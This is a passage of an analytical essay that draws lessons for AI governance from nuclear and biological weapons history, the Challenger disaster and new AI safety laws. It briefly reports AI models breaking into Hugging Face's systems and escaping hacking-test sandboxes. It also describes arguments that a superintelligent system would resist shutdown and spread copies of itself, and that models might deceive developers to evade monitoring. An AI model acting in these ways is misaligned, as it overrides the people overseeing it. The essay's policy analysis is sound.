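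These figures assume that the teams make independent mistakes, but real teams read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If three-quarters of the variance in their estimates comes from shared errors, the lowest estimate averages about 7.7 per cent, so the most optimistic team differs less from the others. But shared errors may also make all five teams too optimistic, and comparing their estimates would not reveal it.

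*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general problem that resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. In the paper, the actors all want what is best for everyone and make unbiased estimates of an action's value, but any one of them can act without the others' consent. In one example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would mistakenly go ahead 16 per cent of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one does is about half.

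Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb. He decided at first to tell nobody, but when war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists may have had the same idea and kept quiet, but they could not prevent Rotblat from sharing it by doing so.

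The suggested remedy is for each actor to allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. In the paper's example, an actor working alone should go ahead if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Teams in a race have little reason to be this cautious, since the one that waits may lose. They also want to win for their own sake, so they may go ahead even when they think the world would be better off if they waited.

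Sometimes the lone actor is right and the majority is too cautious. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises the proposed remedy and cites the original paper's concession that the historical record does not support it. This is a good objection to a general rule of deferring to the majority, but a weaker one where a mistake could kill many people and waiting would do little harm, as at Castle Bravo.

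The arithmetic also makes it hard to tell from a disaster whether a leader was generally overconfident. A government that goes ahead and fails was probably too optimistic about that decision, but its general judgement may have been no worse than that of governments whose errors happened to make them cautious.

### The illusion of control

People may also be biased about their own influence. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, proposed that people become too confident about games of pure chance when the games resemble tests of skill. She expected competition to have this effect, along with choice, familiarity and personal involvement.

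In Langer's first study, people bet on who would draw the higher card against an opponent who acted either confident or nervous. The opponent's manner could not affect the cards, but people bet about 16 cents a round against the nervous opponent and 11 cents against the confident one. In her second study, some office workers chose their own one-dollar lottery ticket and others received one at random. When a researcher later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. In another study, people learned their three lottery numbers either one at a time over several days or all at once. They could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who learned their numbers one at a time, 64 per cent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of those who learned them all at once.

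Langer's card game is the experiment closest to a race, but it does not straightforwardly support the idea that racing makes people overconfident. People bet more against an opponent who seemed weak, so the result fits leaders who look down on their rivals better than leaders who fear them. Manhattan Project scientists thought German physicists were formidable, and Soviet officials thought American biologists were ahead, so by Langer's reasoning both groups should have felt less in control.

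Langer inferred people's beliefs from what they did with their lottery tickets, but people can have other reasons for keeping a ticket. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to exchange a lottery ticket for another one. Fewer than half agreed, although more than 90 per cent of students agreed to a similar exchange of pens. The researchers ruled out the explanation that students overrated their own ticket's chances. The students seem to have worried about how they would feel if they gave away a winning ticket.

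Other researchers have struggled to repeat the result about choice. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, quotes Kühberger and colleagues, who could find only two positive reports and thought the effect might be "highly volatile" if it existed at all. In 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that being able to choose rarely made people feel more likely to succeed unless it actually improved their chances.

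This does not show that people judge their control accurately, because the later studies were mostly about choice, not competition. A lottery is also a poor model of a weapons plant, because a plant director, unlike a ticket holder, has a good deal of control and may overestimate how far it extends.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

There is stronger evidence that the people who advise governments are too sure of themselves. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. The participants came from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

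When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 58 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question. The statements they thought likely were true more often than the others, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

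The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question described. Some were asked for the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. In a race, an analyst who has to judge whether an enemy is building a secret weapon may find the weapon easier to imagine than its absence, and so overestimate the chance that it exists.

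Friedman measured officials' quick answers to a survey, and their judgments may be better when they have weeks to discuss a decision. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. The survey questions also concerned world affairs, so the answers do not show how well a director knows the state of a laboratory. Statements that officials rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time, but accidents are rare, and this result does not mean that a plant with an estimated 10 per cent risk of a leak has a 32 per cent risk.

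Competition did not cause the officials' overconfidence, because they were sitting in a classroom. Members of the public who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident. A race might make this common overconfidence worse by leaving less time to correct it, although the correction can be quick. Randomly selected officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" earns 0.250.

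### Why organisations lose sight of danger

Sensible individuals can still form an organisation that misjudges its control. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. In such systems, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresees, and failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them. Extra safety devices can increase the danger by adding more parts that interact. The false alarm that a bear caused at two air bases in 1962 arose from the kind of interaction Perrow described. The missing filter at Sverdlovsk was a much simpler failure, and a device that stopped the machines when the filter was missing would probably have prevented the release.

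Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations do manage dangerous and complicated work with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes one such organisation, the flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flights without asking a superior, and would not be punished for a false alarm. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched for the same mistake.

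Both theories have merit, but Sagan tested them against the record of American nuclear weapons and thought Perrow's fitted better. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft so often that they soon find out when a procedure is bad, but people guarding against an event that has never happened get no such practice. High reliability also needs money and spare staff. A race can supply the money, as it did at Camp Detrick, but it can also use up the spare staff, as at Windscale.

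Even an organisation that notices a fault may gradually stop worrying about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber rings were supposed to seal. The engineers had expected no damage to the rings. When some came back from earlier flights eroded, they investigated, found reasons to think the damage would stay within limits, and classed it as an acceptable risk. The damage seemed more normal after each safe return.

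In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected them to have broken rules to keep to the schedule. Pressure to launch had affected what everyone regarded as normal. An organisation can thus recognise a risk and later come to misjudge it, without any new reason for confidence. The eight energy releases at Windscale that passed without a fire probably had a similar effect.

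The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the danger. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, and the lowest figures came from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also objected to managers' claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three" because one had eroded only a third of the way through. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

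Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have exaggerated to keep government money coming in, which would be misleading reassurance. Or they might have believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers, a failure of command. NASA was no longer racing the Soviet Union to the Moon, but it still had to compete for funds. Managers in an arms race have the same reason to promise too much, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to ask the engineers.

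The shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011, and two were lost. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent. At the managers' figure, that chance would have been about one in a million.

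## What the history suggests for AI, and how far the comparison holds

NASA's managers and the directors of weapons plants ran machines that almost nobody outside their organisations used. AI companies sell their technology to the public, so lessons from the older programmes may not carry over. Researchers have argued about this mostly in connection with nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software changes faster than uranium and is harder to detect. They add that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has given governments a shared view of the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it helps to know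 which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a good reason to use history for warnings but a weaker one to use it for predictions, because the atomic bomb was invented once and nobody can rerun the 1940s to see which decisions mattered.

Some of the objections to the comparison apply less to biological weapons. As Smithson notes, a weapons plant can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory and look much the same from outside. Disease agents also multiply, as software can. But the biological programmes had no paying customers, unlike AI companies.

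### Customers, courts and copies

Customers find faults that developers miss, because a model that millions of people use will probably meet more odd situations in a day than its developer could think of in a year of testing. AI companies also have to answer to courts, politicians and the press. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions for a planned Senate investigation. Unlike the people downwind of the Sverdlovsk plant, Hugging Face could defend itself, and it could shut down the intrusion on its own, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

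But customers can't find faults in a model they don't have. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect companies to be the first users of their strongest models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. One of the two models in the July incident was unreleased. The gap between what companies use and what they sell may grow as they rely on AI to develop new models.

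Unlike anthrax spores, a model can also work towards a goal. A sound filter stops spores however many times they reach it, but a capable model that meets a barrier may look for a way round. A barrier's record against one model is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform against a better one. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, whatever its aims, and could spread copies of itself through the internet. Experts disagree about how likely that is. People can already copy models, however, and while workers could decontaminate Gruinard, a developer cannot recall every copy of a stolen model.

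AI companies are therefore more likely than the Soviet army to hear about ordinary faults, but they may find it harder to reverse a serious containment failure.

### Someone who can stop the work

The older programmes did better when somebody outside production had the authority to insist on safety. AI companies have safety staff, but the companies' leaders can overrule them, and American state laws have not changed that.

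The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish safety frameworks. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks, so a company could in principle comply by accurately describing weak precautions.

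Even holding a company to its own framework may be difficult. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its framework when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The largest first fine would therefore be less than 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor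 can report that a company ignored its own rules, but an annual audit will not stop a test while it is going wrong.

International promises are weaker still. In 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

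Several researchers in Hatz's review would borrow a stronger rule from nuclear power, under which an operator must show that a risk is below a set limit before going ahead. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to apply such a limit, but a regulator could begin with narrower questions, such as whether a company can show that a model in a hacking test has no route to the internet. The regulator would also need power over the companies doing the most dangerous work. Britain created a nuclear inspectorate after the Windscale fire but did not require Windscale's operator to get a licence from it.

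### Reporting accidents before anyone is hurt

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena found that these two laws and the Illinois law all define the term the same way. The shorter deadline therefore makes no difference for incidents that the definition leaves out.

Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the July incident met all these conditions. Jonathan Snow, of the California governor's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according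 to Mission Local.

A comparable rule would have missed many of the best warnings in the older cases. Apparently nobody fell ill aboard the *Carella*, and the shuttles whose rubber rings had eroded returned safely. Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to report an incident only once it knows the incident shows greater danger, although officials need the report to find that out. They would require reports of surprising behaviour and security failures even when nobody is hurt.

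Wider reporting rules give companies a reason to look less carefully for problems, because they must report whatever they find. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose minimum requirements for risk assessments and would let companies report less urgent incidents periodically, with identifying details removed. OpenAI has itself asked California to toughen SB 53. It disclosed the July incident voluntarily, so it would gain if its rivals had to be equally open, but that is no reason to reject the idea.

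The reports also need to reach people who can use them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Confidentiality may make companies more candid. But if officials don't share the lessons, other developers could repeat the same mistake, as managers at other Soviet plants could have after the release at Sverdlovsk.

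### What outside investigators could see at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the July incident, but on limited terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and focused on one week in July. It says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

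The better complaint is therefore about the investigation's scope rather than censorship. In remarks reported by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena objected that the investigators had worked at OpenAI's discretion and that no government agency had both the expertise and the legal mandate to investigate. They called for a federal body to do so. They have a good case, because the dates OpenAI chose left out its managers' earlier decisions. But it would be unfair to treat OpenAI as worse than a company that refuses outside investigators. Arnold and Llerena themselves note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

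According to The Decoder, METR has said that in a fuller investigation, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the models did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Companies have reason to worry about such access, because an inspectorate holding several developers' secrets would be an obvious target. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

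### Inspectors in Iraq and the Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention never gained an inspectorate, partly because many governments concluded that inspectors could not tell a weapons laboratory from a legitimate one. Smithson thinks the inspections in Iraq showed that they could.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Western intelligence failed to identify Al Hakam, Iraq's desert plant for making biological agents, and wrongly named two other sites as production plants. After Iraq's defeat, the United Nations sent inspectors. Before they arrived, Saddam Hussein ordered the destruction of his biological weapons. Al Hakam's staff pretended that the plant made pesticide and protein, and scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done.

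Some inspectors realised on the first biological inspection that Iraq was lying. The inspectors kept returning, and in 1995 their evidence forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents. They had the Al Hakam plant destroyed the next year. Hussein Kamal, who had directed the programme, added to the pressure on Iraq when he defected in August 1995 with some of its secrets. But the inspectors had found out much more than satellites and spies had before the war.

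American and British experts also visited seven Soviet and Russian sites between 1991 and 1994, by agreement with Moscow. The staff had memorised cover stories and hidden what they could. The visitors still saw enough to conclude that their hosts were misrepresenting some of the work, but their governments never pressed Moscow hard enough to make it close the programme. Inspectors had detected the deception in Iraq too, but Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, while Russia still had nuclear weapons and could not be compelled in the same way.

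An inspectorate for AI companies would be easier to create than one for rival states, because a government can compel a company within its own borders. For inspections between countries, Hatz describes a proposal to check the advanced chips that AI needs rather than the software. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones, but chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Counting them would also reveal little about how carefully anyone was using them. The Iraqi case suggests that inspectors would need to return repeatedly and question the people doing the work.

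### Employees who report problems

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which would have been unthinkable in the Soviet programme. Protection is most useful when an employee understands a danger and managers refuse to listen, as may have happened with the clogged filters at Sverdlovsk.

It would have helped OpenAI less in May 2026, when staff noticed trouble but their leaders did not grasp its importance. The staff needed a rule about whom to tell and what that person must then do.

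### Forecasts that can be scored

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, are the law's closest equivalent to the written forecasts that let historians judge Castle Bravo's planners. But the state's public-records law does not cover them, so outsiders may never get to compare them with what happened. The summaries may also not contain probabilities.

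Small failures happen often enough to test a company's judgement, although nobody can score its forecast of human extinction. Suppose a company runs 20 hacking tests and gives each a 2 per cent chance that a model will reach the internet without permission. If models do so in three tests, the company has almost certainly been too confident, because three or more failures would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the forecasts were right and the tests independent. An official could keep the forecasts sealed until the tests were over.

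A company could still write vague forecasts, or exaggerate every risk to avoid looking overconfident. Scoring would reveal exaggeration as well as overconfidence, because events given a 30 per cent chance should happen about 30 per cent of the time.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

All these remedies could slow a company or country down, and some people think slowing down would itself be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A careful leader can spend six months on safety and still finish first if its careless rival is a year behind, but not if the rival is a week behind. Aschenbrenner thought the United States could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

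Armstrong's model of a race supports the first part of this argument. In the model, when every team's capability is public, a leader that is further ahead takes more precautions. OpenAI's short delay of Astra also suggests that a company near the front has some room for caution.

One reply is that leads do not last. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close, leaving little time for safety research. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two systems can score similarly on an easy test while one is much better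 at hard problems. Still, a country that expects to lose its lead within months would have to use it for safety almost immediately.

Abiri also argues that dropping safety rules often fails to speed up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies. This is probably true of some rules, but safety measures also cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring, for instance, makes its models more expensive to run.

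A leader may also choose not to use its lead to improve safety, even though the lead makes caution easier. The United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, but it still built hundreds more. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people intended.

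A rival might also resist safety rules imposed by the leading country. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China might see a safety regime imposed by an American AI monopoly the same way. Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States had built superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

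The case for racing is strongest when a careful country already has a long lead over a careless one. It is much weaker when two countries are nearly level, because if both race, neither gains much of a lead and both have less time to make their systems safe.

### Gambling with open eyes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also reject a race for monopoly. They think that satellites would easily spot a secret project in the American desert, and that China would sabotage it rather than wait. They hope that fear of such sabotage will deter every state from seeking a monopoly, much as fear of retaliation has helped to prevent nuclear war. This would work only if each government knew roughly how far its rivals had got. The history of the biological weapons programmes is discouraging, since American analysts missed the Soviet expansion while Soviet officials believed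 in an American programme that had ended. Similar mistakes about AI might lead a government to attack a harmless data centre or ignore a dangerous one.

The most worrying prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues is that officials will knowingly accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, who, by their account, set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high. If three countries each took that risk independently, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27 per cent.

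The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but no one can yet calculate the risk from superintelligence, so an official who wants to go ahead can always find a lower estimate. Better estimates would not stop a leader who accepts the risk. Only an agreement that rivals could verify, or someone in the leader's own country with the power to refuse, could do that. People in other countries would share the danger without having a say, like the 400 islanders whom American commanders left on Ailuk.
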